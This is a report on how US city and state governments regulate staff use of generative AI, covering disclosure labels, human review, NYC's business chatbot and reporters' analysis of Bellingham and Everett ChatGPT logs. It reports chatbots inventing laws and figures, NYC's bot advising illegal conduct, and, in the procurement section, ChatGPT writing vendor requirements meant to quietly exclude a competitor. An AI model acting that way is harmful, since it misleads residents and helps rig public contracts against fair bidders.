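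Approval can also depend on the department. Portland, Oregon, approved Copilot in April 2026 for everyone except the Police Bureau. *Portland police are banned from using AI* (Kaye, 2026) used public records to show that police and city technology staff had since held at least eight meetings about using it. They planned for a pilot and, if it succeeded, full deployment, which could eventually give access to more than 1,000 people in the bureau. A police spokesman said the project was in a discovery phase and cited staff shortages. A separate rule for police is reasonable because they handle criminal justice information that would fall into the Minnesota league's highest tier.

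### AI notetakers

An AI notetaker joins an online meeting, records it and produces a transcript or summary. It captures whatever anyone in the meeting mentions, including names that someone writing a prompt could leave out.

The city may not have chosen the tool either, since a consultant or resident can bring an AI notetaker to a meeting that city staff host, and a city's approved-tool list normally binds only its own people. The GovAI Coalition (2024) warned its members that these tools can join automatically and that only the host can remove them. To spot them, it suggested looking for participants with names like "Maria's AI", checking whether a participant is unable to turn on video or audio, and holding a roll call.

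Recording can also break the law. According to Coates' Canons, an employee who sends a bot to record a meeting they don't attend could violate North Carolina's wiretapping law unless a human participant consents. California and Washington generally require everyone in a private conversation to consent, so a notetaker that is legal in Chapel Hill because one participant agreed could be illegal in Long Beach. A proposed class action in California alleges that Otter.ai's notetaker violates state and federal privacy and wiretap laws.

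Consent does not make a transcript accurate. Long Beach lets staff use the transcription built into Microsoft Teams but asks them to turn it off for sensitive or private discussions. The public can request the transcripts, and the city wants to keep sensitive or inaccurate text out of the record. The rule is sensible but relies on someone remembering to stop the transcription when the conversation turns sensitive or private.

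### Do strict lists drive use underground?

In the City of Seattle's *Seattle’s Artificial Intelligence (AI) Vision* (2026), Mayor Katie Wilson argued against simply prohibiting AI, saying that ignoring these tools would not stop people from using them. On 4 May 2026 the city gave all employees Copilot Chat and announced that it would block generally available AI tools it had not fully reviewed and approved.

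Giving staff an approved tool matters as much as blocking others. In Seattle's earlier trial, Copilot users reported saving an average of two and a half hours a week, according to KNKX. Employees who expect savings like that have a strong reason to break a ban if the city offers no alternative. Some Seattle staff used ChatGPT without authorization before the citywide rollout.

A block can stop an employee from opening ChatGPT on a city laptop, but not from retyping a document into a personal phone, where the city would have even less chance of finding out what the employee entered. None of these cities appears to have published figures on personal use before and after a block, so it is hard to know how often this happens. Strict rules may not be the main cause of hidden use. Coates' Canons warns that ambiguous rules can lead to more of it, and a short list of approved tools is at least clear.

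Cambridge's compromise is to encourage staff to use city-approved tools for everything but require them only for sensitive or confidential data. One of the Seattle employees who used ChatGPT wanted help with a fun out-of-office message. Cambridge's rule would probably allow that, so the employee would have no reason to hide it. But employees again have to judge what is sensitive, so the rule needs the kind of specific examples that Coates' Canons recommends. Seattle's approach requires less judgment, but it depends on Copilot being good enough that staff don't look for other tools.

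## When must a government say that it used AI?

In February 2025, after heavy snow in Bellingham, Washington, resident Bre Garcia emailed the city to complain about unplowed streets. An employee pasted her email into ChatGPT, asked for a reply that acknowledged her concerns, added four words to the result and sent it. Sanford reported that Garcia found out only when reporters showed her the chat log. "I was totally dismissed," she said. Bellingham's mayor, Kim Lund, wasn't sure when asked whether the public should have the right to know that a message is AI-generated.

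Many governments want staff to disclose AI use in some way, but they differ on when disclosure is required and what the notice must include.

### Labels, inventories and explanations

Governments use the word "transparency" for at least three things. A label marks a particular document as produced with the help of AI. An inventory lists the AI systems a government uses. An explanation describes how a system works and what data it relies on.

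San Francisco's *Responsible Use of AI in City Government* says employees should disclose AI use in public-facing or sensitive work and notify anyone the use directly affects. They should also record their tools in the inventory that the city's 2024 ordinance requires.

Liu contrasts Spokane's definition of transparency with San José's. Spokane's is mainly about explanation and doesn't specify who has to understand a system, so a file in the IT department might satisfy it. San José's definition also covers the public, and the city publishes an inventory of its tools that lists their functions and technical details.

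Neither city's definition would have helped Garcia much. She might have learned from an inventory that Bellingham used ChatGPT, but not that it had written the email she was reading. Inventories are more useful to journalists and council members who want to know what a government has bought, and to the government itself.

They are also hard to complete because staff have to recognize which software counts. WaTech's *Governor's Executive Order on Generative AI* gives figures for automated decision systems, an older category that includes software for making decisions about people. Washington's state agencies identified 31 such systems among 6,125 applications in 2022 and 129 among 8,379 in 2023. The number of these systems quadrupled while the number of applications grew by about 37%, so at least some of the increase in systems probably came from better counting.

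Since December 2025, Washington has also required agencies to mark which applications in their annual inventories use AI and which use generative AI. A free chatbot that an employee opens in a browser will probably never appear in these inventories.

### What triggers a label, and what goes in it

Washington State's 2023 guidelines call for the most detailed disclosure. All AI-generated content used in government business should carry a label giving the model, the exact prompt and the name of the person who reviewed the output. Reporters found that few public documents carry such a label.

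The 2023 guidelines still stand, but only as advice to state agencies. WaTech's binding *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2025) links to them without replacing them, and it does not require labelling. Agencies must be transparent about how they process personal information with AI, but they may do that in an ordinary privacy notice. An agency that publishes an AI-written report without a label therefore goes against the state's advice but does not violate its policy.

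Pennsylvania requires state employees to disclose generative AI use even if it produced only part of the content, according to WPSU's *Public access to Pennsylvania officials' AI conversations may be limited*. The notice must be prominent, indicate whether AI generated all or part of the content, and identify the system and version.

A state housing plan shows how officials interpret that trigger. An employee had asked ChatGPT to summarize an article on land use reform, and the governor's Housing Action Plan later used similar language. The administration told WPSU that the plan needed no disclosure because the summary "did not meaningfully influence decision-making" or determine the plan's content. The administration may well be right that no disclosure was due, since housing advocates commonly make the same proposals and AI may not have generated any of the plan's text. But it added a test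 of influence that is much looser than the rule WPSU quotes, and the officials who wrote a document would usually judge for themselves what influenced them.

The early policies that Practical Law summarized also commonly covered labelling. In their 2023 guidelines, some cities asked for a footer naming the tool and its version. Seattle and San José have since revised their early documents, and MRSC lists attribution among the subjects of Seattle's 2025 policy. MRSC still offers other governments the 2023 version of Boston's text as an example.

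Everett and Bellingham set higher thresholds for disclosure, or none. Everett's August 2025 draft recommended that staff cite generative AI when they use it for "more than mere language refinement". An editorial in The Daily Herald, the local newspaper, described this recommendation as a requirement, which would be a much stronger rule. Bellingham's IT director, Don Burdick, argued that employees who review a chatbot's output before sending it take responsibility for it, so they don't need to disclose where it came from. Neither city appears to have published a final text.

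Oregon has the most detailed trigger of these governments. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Usage Policy* (2026) for state agencies took effect on 16 June and replaced an interim memo from February. An attachment, the State of Oregon's *User disclosure mechanism* (2026), separates low-risk uses that need a label from those that do not:

- **Label:** significant content creation beyond editing and proofreading, such as translating a document or transcribing an entire meeting.
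- **No label:** brainstorming before anyone drafts the text, or suggested edits to a document that a person mainly wrote.
- **In between:** staff use their judgment, and ask whether a reasonable person would feel misled on learning later that AI was involved.

Oregon also reverses the early approach to what a label should say. Its labels must not name the model, make claims about training data or include legalistic explanations. The state suggests short phrases such as "AI-assisted draft. Reviewed by staff." This is an improvement for most readers, since knowing the model's version does little to help a resident decide whether to trust a letter. The version would help an investigator trace an error, but the government could keep it in its own files. Oregon is still developing its rules for higher-risk uses.

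### A legal duty for chatbots

Section 6 of the Washington State Legislature's *E2SHB 1170* will require government agencies to tell people that they are interacting with an AI system, before or at the time of the interaction. The requirement covers conversations but not documents. The notice must be conspicuous and in plain language, and it may not use a "dark pattern", meaning a design that manipulates or misleads users. Agencies may provide the notice through a link to a separate page. The law takes effect on 1 February 2027, according to WaTech's *April 2026 Privacy Points* (2026).

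The bill covered local governments only after a Senate committee added duties for government agencies. The Association of Washington Cities had taken no position on it until then, according to its *AI content bill now includes local government requirements* (2026).

Burdick expects Bellingham to have a chatbot on its website eventually, and this law would apply to it. The law would probably not apply to an email like Garcia's, because a city employee sent the reply. A resident who emails the city about snowplows may therefore get the same text as a chatbot user, but no notice that AI was used.

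### Atlanta's images

In June 2026, Atlanta's council approved a resolution calling on the city to prioritize "human-created visual media" in its official communications. Abusaid (2026) reported in *'AI slop' resolution seeks to reel in city's use of artificial intelligence* that council member Kelsea Bond, who named the resolution "Stop AI slop", had noticed strange images on the city's social media accounts. Bond thinks the city should disclose its use of AI.

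The city confirmed that AI had generated a picture of teenagers at a skating rink. It said other images Bond had flagged came from Adobe Stock, a commercial image library. These apparently included a domestic violence awareness campaign picture in which two people's hands seem to merge.

Even with that answer, the stock images could be AI-generated, because image libraries can sell AI-generated pictures too. Labelling rules that apply when an employee uses AI would not cover these images, since an employee who buys a finished picture has not used AI. Oregon's question about whether people would feel misled could cover the purchase, but only if the employee knows how the picture was made.

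Atlanta's communications chief, Allison Fouché, said that AI speeds up production and that her team reviews all content before publication. This resembles Burdick's argument, but review is a weaker substitute for disclosure when the content is an image. Even Bellingham's communications director, Melissa Morin, said she would be far less comfortable publishing an AI image without a label, because staff do not check or rework images the way they do text. Fact-checking, which can catch a wrong date in a letter, doesn't work on an image of a teenager who doesn't exist.

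### One email, ten revisions

Suppose a public works employee pastes a resident's complaint into a chatbot and asks for a reply. The employee uses ten more prompts to shorten the reply, soften its tone and correct a date, then checks the final version and emails it. In a second case, the employee writes the reply and uses ten prompts only to polish it. The table shows how each government's wording would apply to both cases if the employee worked there.

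| Rule | AI writes the first draft | Employee writes it, AI polishes it | Content of the notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington State guidelines (2023) | Label | Unclear | Model, exact prompt, reviewer's name |
| Pennsylvania | Label | Label if AI generated any of the text | System and version, displayed prominently |
| Oregon (2026) | Label | Probably no label | A short plain phrase |
| San Francisco | Disclose | Disclose, on a literal reading | That staff used AI |
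| Everett (2025 draft) | Citation recommended | No citation | A citation |
| Bellingham's IT director | No label after review | No label after review | None |

Whether the email needs a label usually depends on how much of the text came from the chatbot, and the number of revisions makes almost no difference. The revisions do affect the content of Washington's label, which would have to include all eleven prompts if staff took the guidelines literally. The label could easily be longer than the email, and the first prompt would repeat the resident's complaint.

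Oregon's rule is unclear about AI edits to external documents. The state exempts suggested edits but also says that external-facing content needs disclosure. Taken alone, the second provision would require a label on every AI-proofread email to a resident. The question about feeling misled suggests that these emails don't need one, since few people would mind learning that AI had corrected the punctuation. Oregon could resolve this by stating that the exemption also covers external documents.

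### Can staff apply a labelling rule?

Coates' Canons argues that vague disclosure requirements will cause problems in practice. For example, a rule may leave unclear whether it covers internal messages, external ones or both, how it applies when an employee heavily reworks an idea or first draft from AI, and whether someone who goes through dozens of prompts must report or label every version.

The criticism is strong against Washington's guidelines, which cover all AI-generated content without saying how much a person must rewrite a document before the guidelines no longer apply. It is weaker against Oregon's rule, which requires a label when the reader sees the content. One label on the finished document is therefore enough, however many drafts came before it. Some cases will still be hard, but staff already make similar judgments about when to credit a colleague or an outside report.

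Coates' Canons also points out that local governments generally don't make employees label their use of other technology. Nobody expects employees to disclose that they used a spell checker, and mayors have long signed letters that their staff wrote. This is a good reason to exempt AI editing from disclosure. It is less convincing for a complete reply like the one Garcia received, because a staff member who drafts a mayor's letter has at least read the one it answers. Garcia objected that perhaps nobody had thought seriously about what she wrote.

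A label alone would not show that anybody had reviewed the text. The Washington AI Task Force's *Interim Report* (2025) recommends that police officers attest that they have reviewed AI-assisted reports for accuracy, and that police agencies publicly disclose the AI technologies they use. Attesting to a review takes more work than adding a label, so it suits police reports better than routine email.

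Burdick's position avoids all this work and keeps responsibility with a person, but readers have to take the review on trust. The AI Governance Institute's *ChatGPT Wrote Kingsland's Laws. No One Was Told* (2026) summarizes an investigation by the publication Transformer into the ChatGPT account of Lee Spell, the city manager of Kingsland, Georgia. ChatGPT wrote one anti-discrimination policy from a single prompt, and the council passed it four days later with only the contact details changed. Nobody told the council before its votes that AI had drafted the measures.

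Spell said that every ordinance receives human review, and a short chat session does not show how long he spent reading the result. Kingsland has no AI policy, so he broke no labelling rule. By Burdick's reasoning, Spell's review would have made disclosure unnecessary. But the council members also had to review the text, and they might have read it more closely if they had known where it came from.

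### Do labels cost trust?

Officials may fear that a label will make residents trust a message less. Coates' Canons cites a 2026 NBC News poll in which 57% of registered voters said AI's risks outweigh its benefits and 26% felt positive about AI. *'An extra layer of protection'* (Berlin, 2026) also reported that experts warned AI tools can threaten how the public sees government.

The poll measured attitudes to AI in general, though, not reactions to a labelled letter from city hall. If residents do distrust AI-written replies, the information matters to them, which is also a reason to disclose it. Garcia's reaction suggests that finding out later can also damage trust, but she is one person and might have been just as annoyed by a label. A city could test this cheaply by labelling half of its AI-drafted replies for a few months and asking all the recipients how well it had handled their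 complaints.

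## Who is responsible when the output is wrong?

Most governments hold the employee who used the AI tool responsible for mistakes in its output. San Francisco makes users accountable for any AI-generated content they use or share, according to Smart Cities Dive, and most of the local frameworks that CDT analyzed take a similar approach.

Governments already treat other work this way, so an employee who sends a letter with the wrong deadline cannot blame the template. But employees often don't choose the AI tool, and they may have little time to check its output. According to BG Blog's *Austin’s AI Policy Seeks To Balance Trust, Transparency*, an earlier Austin council resolution emphasized that employees should not be accountable for errors beyond their control. The council's 2025 resolution does not repeat this point.

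Covington, Kentucky, also involves managers by requiring a department head to approve any AI product employees use for work, LINK nky reported. The department head shares responsibility for the choice of tool but will rarely see what it produces. The city's *Covington AI policy* (2025) also counts the mayor and commissioners as employees. San José's policy covers interns, consultants and volunteers but does not name elected officials, who can also publish false claims.

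San José divides AI oversight among several offices. The chief information officer is in charge of technology overall, the information security officer oversees the security of AI systems, and the digital privacy officer coordinates AI reviews. Users must follow the policy. The city does not explain who is at fault if an approved tool makes an error that a careful employee would have missed.

Councils mostly set rules and ask for reports. In Arlington, Texas, the city council itself adopted the AI policy in a June 2026 resolution, by a 9–0 vote. That makes the council responsible for the rules, but it will rarely see a particular letter or memo before a resident does.

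### Checks before anyone relies on the output

Governments use at least six kinds of check, and each misses something.

| Check | Example | What it can catch | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI review before purchase | San José | An unsuitable or poorly documented product | A mistake in one particular answer |
| Signed form | Centralia | Confusion about what the rules allow | Mistakes by people who know the rules |
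| Human review | Baltimore | Wrong names, dates and figures | Errors the reviewer lacks the time or knowledge to notice |
| Incident report | San José | A tool that keeps causing harm | Harm that nobody notices or admits |
| Discipline | San José; Lebanon, New Hampshire | Carelessness, mainly by deterring it | Honest mistakes |
| Audit | Austin; Fort Worth | Patterns across departments | Use that the auditors don't know about |

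In San José, a department buying an AI system must require the vendor to disclose its use of AI and, if the privacy officer asks, provide technical documentation. Vendors normally do this on a form called an AI FactSheet. The form can help the city spot a vendor that can't explain how its product works, but it doesn't show whether a particular answer will be right. Employees can also use free chatbots without going through purchasing.

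Centralia's check is much simpler. Its staff must sign a form that outlines when AI use is appropriate, Hayes reported. An employee who has signed can't easily claim not to have known the rules, which would help the city defend a disciplinary decision. Signing the form doesn't verify anything the AI produces, and people often sign workplace forms without reading them closely. Still, the form costs almost nothing, and a small city may not have the staff to review every product as San José does.

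### What counts as human review?

Baltimore has one of the clearest rules on checking output. The mayor's 2024 executive order bars staff from using generative AI for decisions or public communications unless they "fact check or refine" the result, according to Route Fifty. A database at Colombia's Universidad de los Andes lists the order, *Mayoral Executive Order Establishing Principles and Policy*, as still in force.

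Under this rule, skipping the check is a violation even if the text turns out to be correct, so a manager can enforce it without waiting for a mistake. The word "refine" weakens the rule, though, because an employee could shorten a paragraph and soften its tone but leave a wrong figure in it. The wording may be Route Fifty's paraphrase, but a city that copies the rule should require fact-checking in every case.

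Baltimore requires staff to disclose when material for decision-makers contains substantial generative AI output, according to the City of Baltimore's *Mayor Scott Issues Executive Order on Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024). This gives decision-makers a reason to check the material again. The order also set up an advisory group of city agencies and outside members to oversee compliance.

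Austin City Council's *Resolution No. 20250424-055* (2025) sets a broader rule. It covers every use of AI, even tidying up an internal email, so staff may come to treat the review as a formality.

Neither city's rule appears to set a minimum review time. Reading a 200-word reply to a resident takes about a minute, but checking it takes longer if it says that crews plowed a street on Tuesday, because the employee has to look that up or call the streets department. To check a summary of a consultant's report, someone may have to read the report, which is the work the chatbot was supposed to save. By contrast, the clerk who accepted 50 permit recommendations in ten minutes would have spent 12 seconds on each.

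Review therefore reduces the time that AI saves. Seattle's Copilot users reported savings that work out to about half an hour per working day. A city that wants careful review has to let staff spend some of that time on it. If managers expect the whole saving, staff will probably check less carefully.

Reviewers also need enough knowledge to recognize a mistake. An employee who doesn't speak Spanish cannot check a Spanish notice. Eureka, California, has a rare rule on this. Its council voted to prohibit employees from using AI for work outside their job expertise, according to Government Technology.

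Eureka's rule is sensible but hard to apply. Shortly after the vote, a city employee gave the council a presentation with several AI-generated images and a disclaimer about AI use. If the employee was not an illustrator, the images might count as work outside their expertise, but few people would think checking a slide requires an illustrator's training.

No policy appears to fully define an adequate review or to measure whether staff carry one out. Washington State's suggested label includes the reviewer's name. Under San José's guidelines, several people should review high-risk work, but one careful reviewer may catch more errors than three who each assume the others have checked. A better rule would be for staff to compare every name, date, amount and legal claim with a source. A city could measure compliance by checking 20 AI-assisted letters a month and counting the errors that reviewers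 missed.

### Reports, penalties and audits

San José employees who learn that an AI has caused harm must tell their supervisor, the digital privacy officer and the Office of Employee Relations within 24 hours. This rule could help the city notice when one product is causing trouble in several departments. It doesn't cover near misses, such as an invented regulation that an employee spots before sending a letter, although these would reveal the same weakness without harming residents.

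San José may also hear about fewer incidents than it should, because employees who break its AI policy risk discipline, up to dismissal. An employee who failed to check an answer would have to report the resulting harm to their supervisor and the personnel office. The city could encourage reporting by promising leniency to employees who come forward quickly.

If a contractor breaks the policy while running an AI system for San José, the city may treat the violation as a breach of contract or seek damages.

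News coverage of these policies mentions possible penalties but no actual ones. Personnel files are often confidential, so a reprimand could easily go unreported. Bellingham opened an investigation into the employee who used ChatGPT to help exclude a vendor, but that case was more about the employee's intentions than a mistake in the output. Kingsland, Georgia, had no AI policy under which it could penalize its city manager.

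Austin's council asked for annual audits, which cover many uses at once, and a public report on what each system does, what data it uses and what risks of bias or misuse the auditors find. If a tool shows discriminatory bias that breaks the city's guidelines, the city should suspend it immediately until someone fixes it.

The council also wanted to protect the city's own workers from AI errors. It directed the manager to write guidelines that rule out employment decisions based solely on AI. The manager only has to establish procedures that "explore" a further protection, which would let workers contest decisions that AI influenced, with a guaranteed human review and a right to appeal.

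*Staff Response to Artificial Intelligence Resolution 20250424-055* (Laake, 2025) gave Austin's city council the staff's final report on 23 December, after the council had asked for an update by 7 October. The city then planned to keep a public AI registry and publish nonconfidential audit findings, according to Hoodline's *Austin City Hall Puts AI on a Short Leash* (2026). The city could still withhold findings it considers confidential, and some of those might concern serious errors.

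The City of Fort Worth's *Artificial Intelligence Audit* (2026) drew on interviews with selected employees who used AI and a review of materials they had made with it. It concluded that management had made efforts to ensure proper governance, citing an AI committee charter and a policy that the city wrote in 2023 and updated in December 2025. This is useful evidence that the city has rules and people in charge of them. It doesn't establish how often AI-assisted work contains errors, and interviews with known users will miss employees who hide their use.

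### New York City's chatbot

All these rules are harder to apply when a chatbot answers the public directly, because no employee sees the answer first. New York City launched such a chatbot for business owners in autumn 2023. The city announced the pilot, together with a plan for evaluating AI tools, in *Mayor Adams Releases First-of-Its-Kind Plan For Responsible Artificial Intelligence Use* (2023).

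In early 2024, reporters from two nonprofit newsrooms, The Markup and THE CITY, found that the chatbot gave advice that would break the law if followed. It said that employers could take a cut of workers' tips and that landlords could turn away tenants with Section 8 vouchers, a federal rent subsidy. The Associated Press found more examples, according to the UNC School of Government's *Unpacking the Potential Risks of Generative AI Chatbots on Local Government Websites*. The chatbot said an employer could fire a worker for complaining about sexual harassment, although such a firing is illegal.

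New York City kept its malfunctioning chatbot online. Mayor Eric Adams promised to fix the problems, and the city changed the page's warning to describe the chatbot as "a beta product", according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024). Officials later improved some answers and apparently limited the questions it would take. They also told users not to treat its responses as legal or professional advice, even though the service was meant to explain city rules to businesses.

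In March 2025 the city expanded the chatbot to cover general government services. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) found that it still gave inconsistent answers. When auditors asked twice about business trash disposal, the chatbot refused to answer the first time and gave a detailed answer the second. Typing "nyc" instead of "NYC" could also change the result.

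The comptroller and the technology office disagreed about how bad the problem was. Users asked more than 2,200 questions in July and August 2025. Of the 70 people who rated an answer, 50 gave it a thumbs down. The comptroller reported this as 71% negative feedback, while the office reported it as about 2.25% of all responses. Neither figure measures accuracy well, because people who get a bad answer are probably more likely to leave a rating, and the office's method counts everyone who left no rating as satisfied.

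The office also claimed more than 95% accuracy. The comptroller recalculated the rate using all the questions people asked and got between 84.8% and 92.7% for August. Even at the higher rate, about seven questions in 100 did not get an accurate answer, and a business owner has no way to tell which ones.

The comptroller recommended structured tests to find the chatbot's flaws. The office disagreed, saying it already ran such tests, but gave the auditors only a one-page summary of a 2023 test. The office had no plans to move the chatbot out of beta testing.

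The city eventually took the chatbot down because of a budget gap. A member of the new mayor's transition team had seen the news reports and suggested cutting it to save money, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). In January 2026, Mayor Zohran Mamdani called it "functionally unusable" and said it cost about half a million dollars. It was offline by 4 February, almost two years after the first reports. The Markup's article doesn't mention anyone being disciplined.

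A rule like San José's might have ended New York's chatbot sooner. San José must stop using an AI system that no longer provides a positive outcome, unless the chief information officer makes an exception. But staff or the privacy officer decide whether the outcome is positive, and New York's technology office believed its chatbot worked well. An outside body, such as the comptroller, would have been a better judge.

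Baltimore's rule on public communications, read literally, would prevent a city from running such a chatbot, since nobody can fact-check an answer before the user reads it. Austin's requirement is easier to meet, because a "process" for review could mean checking a sample of answers each week. Sampling would not help the first person to get a wrong answer, but could limit how many others get the same one.

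### Who pays for a wrong answer?

These policies assign responsibility for errors within the local government, but they generally do not settle whether a resident who relied on an error can recover any money.

The UNC School of Government's guide discusses a Canadian case in which Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could apply for a bereavement fare after booking. The airline refused the refund and argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected that argument, found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, and ordered it to pay a partial refund, damages and fees. The tribunal held the airline responsible for all information on its website, whether from a static page or a chatbot.

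The decision does not bind American courts, and local governments have defenses that airlines lack. North Carolina courts have not ruled on the question. According to the guide, liability there would depend partly on whether the government had waived its immunity by buying insurance and whether a court treated the chatbot as a governmental function.

The guide suggests clearly warning users that the chatbot can be wrong and that they should confirm its answers with an official. This may protect the government, but it leaves the checking to the person who knows least about the rules. The guide also questions whether a chatbot is useful if people have to verify its answers. A builder who gets the wrong septic requirements from a county's chatbot could use a screenshot to dispute the mistake, but might still have to pay to move the system.

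## Do employees follow the rules?

Governments can tell staff to check AI output, label it and keep confidential data out of AI tools, but few measure whether staff comply. The most detailed evidence comes from reporters. In 2025 two Washington State newsrooms, KNKX and Cascade PBS, asked nearly a dozen cities for two years of ChatGPT logs and received thousands of pages. They found some breaches of written rules, and many questionable uses that broke no AI rule because the city did not yet have one.

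Most of the published findings concern Bellingham and Everett, which answered fastest and most fully. The reporters don't consider the two cities outliers, and the cities' logs came from nearly every department, according to OPB. Most of the conversations were mundane. Staff asked ChatGPT to debug code, format spreadsheets, summarize meeting notes and soften the tone of emails. A firefighter used it to invent medical emergencies for training recruits.

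The logs can't show how often any of this happened. Bellingham's mayor, Kim Lund, had used ChatGPT and Claude for work without logging in, so the city had no record of those chats to hand over. Several logs end with an employee asking ChatGPT how to export their history, so some staff probably gathered their own records and could have left conversations out.

### Errors that staff caught

Staff corrected most of the mistakes that the reporters found in ChatGPT's drafts. When a Bellingham planner asked for help with the city's comprehensive plan, the long-range document that guides development, ChatGPT made up passenger figures for the local airport. When an Everett police officer asked for a social media policy, it cited a state law that doesn't exist. It also cited a nonexistent document to an Everett finance official, who replied that it had quoted paragraphs "that have totally different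 information in them".

Everett's comprehensive plan is the best example of review working. An employee told ChatGPT that accuracy was the top priority, but noticed that it repeatedly gave the wrong percentages of residents in each racial group who struggle with housing costs. The city council later approved updates that included large paragraphs of ChatGPT's text, and the published documents don't appear to contain factual errors. Mayor Cassie Franklin credited the number of people who oversee the plan. By contrast, a reply to a resident's complaint may have only one reviewer.

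Another Everett employee asked ChatGPT for the main themes in public comments on the draft plan. It put 29 comments in a "high growth" category and reported significant concern about the pace of development. The employee had looked through the comments and thought their overall tone favored more housing. With 3,000 comments, the employee would probably have had to trust the summary, and the council might have heard that residents opposed something they supported.

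It is harder to tell whether anybody checked the reply to Bre Garcia, the Bellingham resident who complained about unplowed streets. The employee's prompt asked ChatGPT to tell her that crews had been out plowing. The email Garcia received said that crews had made multiple trips to her own street, Sanford reported. The published part of the prompt doesn't mention her street, so that detail might have come from the rest of the prompt or the four words the employee added, or ChatGPT might have made it up.

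A chat log can't prove that nobody checked an answer, because it doesn't record checks made elsewhere, such as a phone call to the streets department. It also doesn't identify errors that everyone missed, which look like correct answers until someone compares them with another source. The finding that staff corrected most errors therefore applies only to errors the reporters could recognize.

### Confidential data

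Before releasing the logs, records officers had to black out some of what staff had entered. An IT employee in Bellingham had given ChatGPT the city's computer code for tracking homeless encampments and asked for help fixing it. The city redacted much of that conversation because releasing it could have exposed security weaknesses. It also redacted a detective's chats about an open case. In Everett, some police records contained information from performance reviews.

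The redactions probably understate the problem, because many other logs contained sensitive personal information that the cities had to release, since it did not meet the legal test for redaction.

A redaction means only that the city could lawfully withhold the information from the public, not that an employee broke an AI rule. But staff training in Bellingham warned against entering confidential information. If the IT employee and the detective had already taken that training, both very likely went against it.

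The encampment code shows why a general warning may fail. Someone who would never paste a Social Security number into a chatbot may not think of computer code as confidential. Bellingham's IT director, Don Burdick, said the city was already learning how to make its expectations clearer.

### Missing labels

None of the records the reporters reviewed included a disclosure that AI had helped produce them. For most of the documents, this broke no rule. Washington State's 2023 guidelines call for labels, but they only advise state agencies and don't bind city employees.

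AI use in Everett sometimes went against the city's own advice. In mid-2024 the IT department told staff to clearly label AI-generated material released to outside audiences "for the purpose of public policy decision making". The following spring, Franklin sent US Representative Rick Larsen a letter asking him to co-sponsor a bill that would have helped cities buy drones for their police. ChatGPT had written the entire letter from a three-sentence prompt, but the letter was not labeled as AI-generated.

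A mayor's request to a member of Congress about a bill clearly counts as public policy decision making under the guidance. Franklin couldn't remember whether her staff had told her that AI wrote the letter, but said she was "quite comfortable with them using it". She had also told the reporters that people would want to know when government uses AI. Staff have little reason to follow advice on labeling AI use if the person signing the letter doesn't ask about it.

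Bellingham had no such guidance. Lund's assistant used ChatGPT to write a letter supporting the Lummi Nation's application for a state grant to hire a crime victims coordinator. About half the sentences in the final letter fully or partly matched the chatbot's. Lund doubted that labels would be necessary in the end, because AI was becoming so common.

Some of Bellingham's unlabelled messages are more likely to bother their readers than that letter. When a senior citizen wrote that he could not afford his utilities, an official pasted his email into ChatGPT and asked for "a sympathetic response". The result included the sentence "I hear your frustration." No city rule required the official to tell the man about using ChatGPT.

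### Grant applications

A Bellingham planner also used ChatGPT when seeking state funds for cycling and pedestrian safety. The planner asked it whether the project would benefit underrepresented communities and told it to find the answer on the city's website. Emily Bender, a University of Washington linguist and critic of AI, objected that funders ask such questions to make applicants think about them.

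Everett went further when it applied to the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) for $7 million in affordable housing money. An employee uploaded project documents and had ChatGPT write large sections of the application, including a racial equity narrative. ChatGPT also wrote more than 20 letters of support for local leaders, organizations and members of Congress to sign, and a template for an email asking whether they would be comfortable signing. Almost all of the 23 letters in the final application were identical to ChatGPT's versions.

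Applicants often draft letters for their supporters, and each signer could refuse or rewrite the text. But funders use these letters to judge how widely people support a project. If one employee can produce 23 distinct letters in an afternoon, the number of letters is much weaker evidence of that support than it used to be.

Franklin was not aware of any HUD policy on AI-written applications, and HUD did not respond to the reporters. Rules vary among federal agencies. In July 2025 the National Institutes of Health announced that it would stop considering applications substantially developed by AI and might suspend funding if it detected AI after making an award. Everett could have lost the grant if it had applied there the same way. A city policy that covers grants should therefore tell staff to check the funder's rules as well as the city's.

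### The Bellingham contract

The most serious allegation based on the logs concerns Bellingham's purchase of utility billing software. KNKX reconstructed most of what happened from one employee's chats.

In January 2025 the city assigned the employee to lead the replacement of its old software. The employee asked other Washington cities what they used and arranged for five vendors to demonstrate their products to staff from finance, IT and public works. The group narrowed the choice to VertexOne and Origin SmartCity. After a second round of demonstrations, the employee told a colleague that everyone strongly preferred VertexOne's technology.

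State law generally requires a city to invite competing proposals for a contract like this. The employee complained in a draft email that doing so would only mean "jumping through hoops", then asked ChatGPT to make the line more respectful of the process. The employee also asked about using a contract that the city of Kent was drafting with VertexOne. Bellingham's purchasing manager refused and said the city had to follow its standard procedure.

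The employee then used ChatGPT to help write the request for proposals and a checklist of requirements for vendors. In one prompt, the employee asked for requirements that would "favor VertexOne over Origin Smart City". Two of the five it generated appear word for word in the final checklist.

ChatGPT had also mentioned that Origin used another company's software for part of its platform. When the employee asked for a requirement that would quietly exclude Origin, ChatGPT did not question the request and wrote one barring software that relies on a third-party platform. The city used that wording too. In all, at least 16 of the checklist's 350 requirements matched ChatGPT's text exactly.

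The city accepted proposals for 13 days, the shortest period the law allows, and 13 companies applied. The employee sat on the selection committee. Every member gave VertexOne full marks in every category except cost, and VertexOne won with 275 points to Origin's 190. VertexOne had proposed about $2.5 million for five years, and Origin $1.45 million. Lund approved the contract in June 2025.

The biased requirements may not have decided the result. The clause aimed at Origin did not eliminate it, since it still came second, and staff from several departments seem to have preferred VertexOne before anyone wrote the checklist. But the committee's scores are not an independent check, because its members used a scoring sheet that ChatGPT had partly written. The records contain no sign that the employee had a financial interest in VertexOne.

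Andrew Hamilton, a lawyer who specializes in procurement fraud, called the exchanges a "major red flag", though he wouldn't reach a legal conclusion without all the facts. He said biased requirements are usually technical and hard for an outsider to detect, and tend to come to light through whistleblowers. In Bellingham, the employee had typed the reason for the requirement into the chat. An employee who thought up the same clause without a chatbot would have left no such evidence, so the case doesn't show that chatbots make this kind of misconduct more common, and they may make it easier to catch.

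The city brought in an independent investigator after the reporters asked for comment in December 2025. Lund called the allegations very serious, but said an initial assessment suggested "more context than what's available at face value". She expected the investigation to finish in early 2026. The city does not appear to have published the outcome, and nobody has publicly found that the employee did anything wrong.

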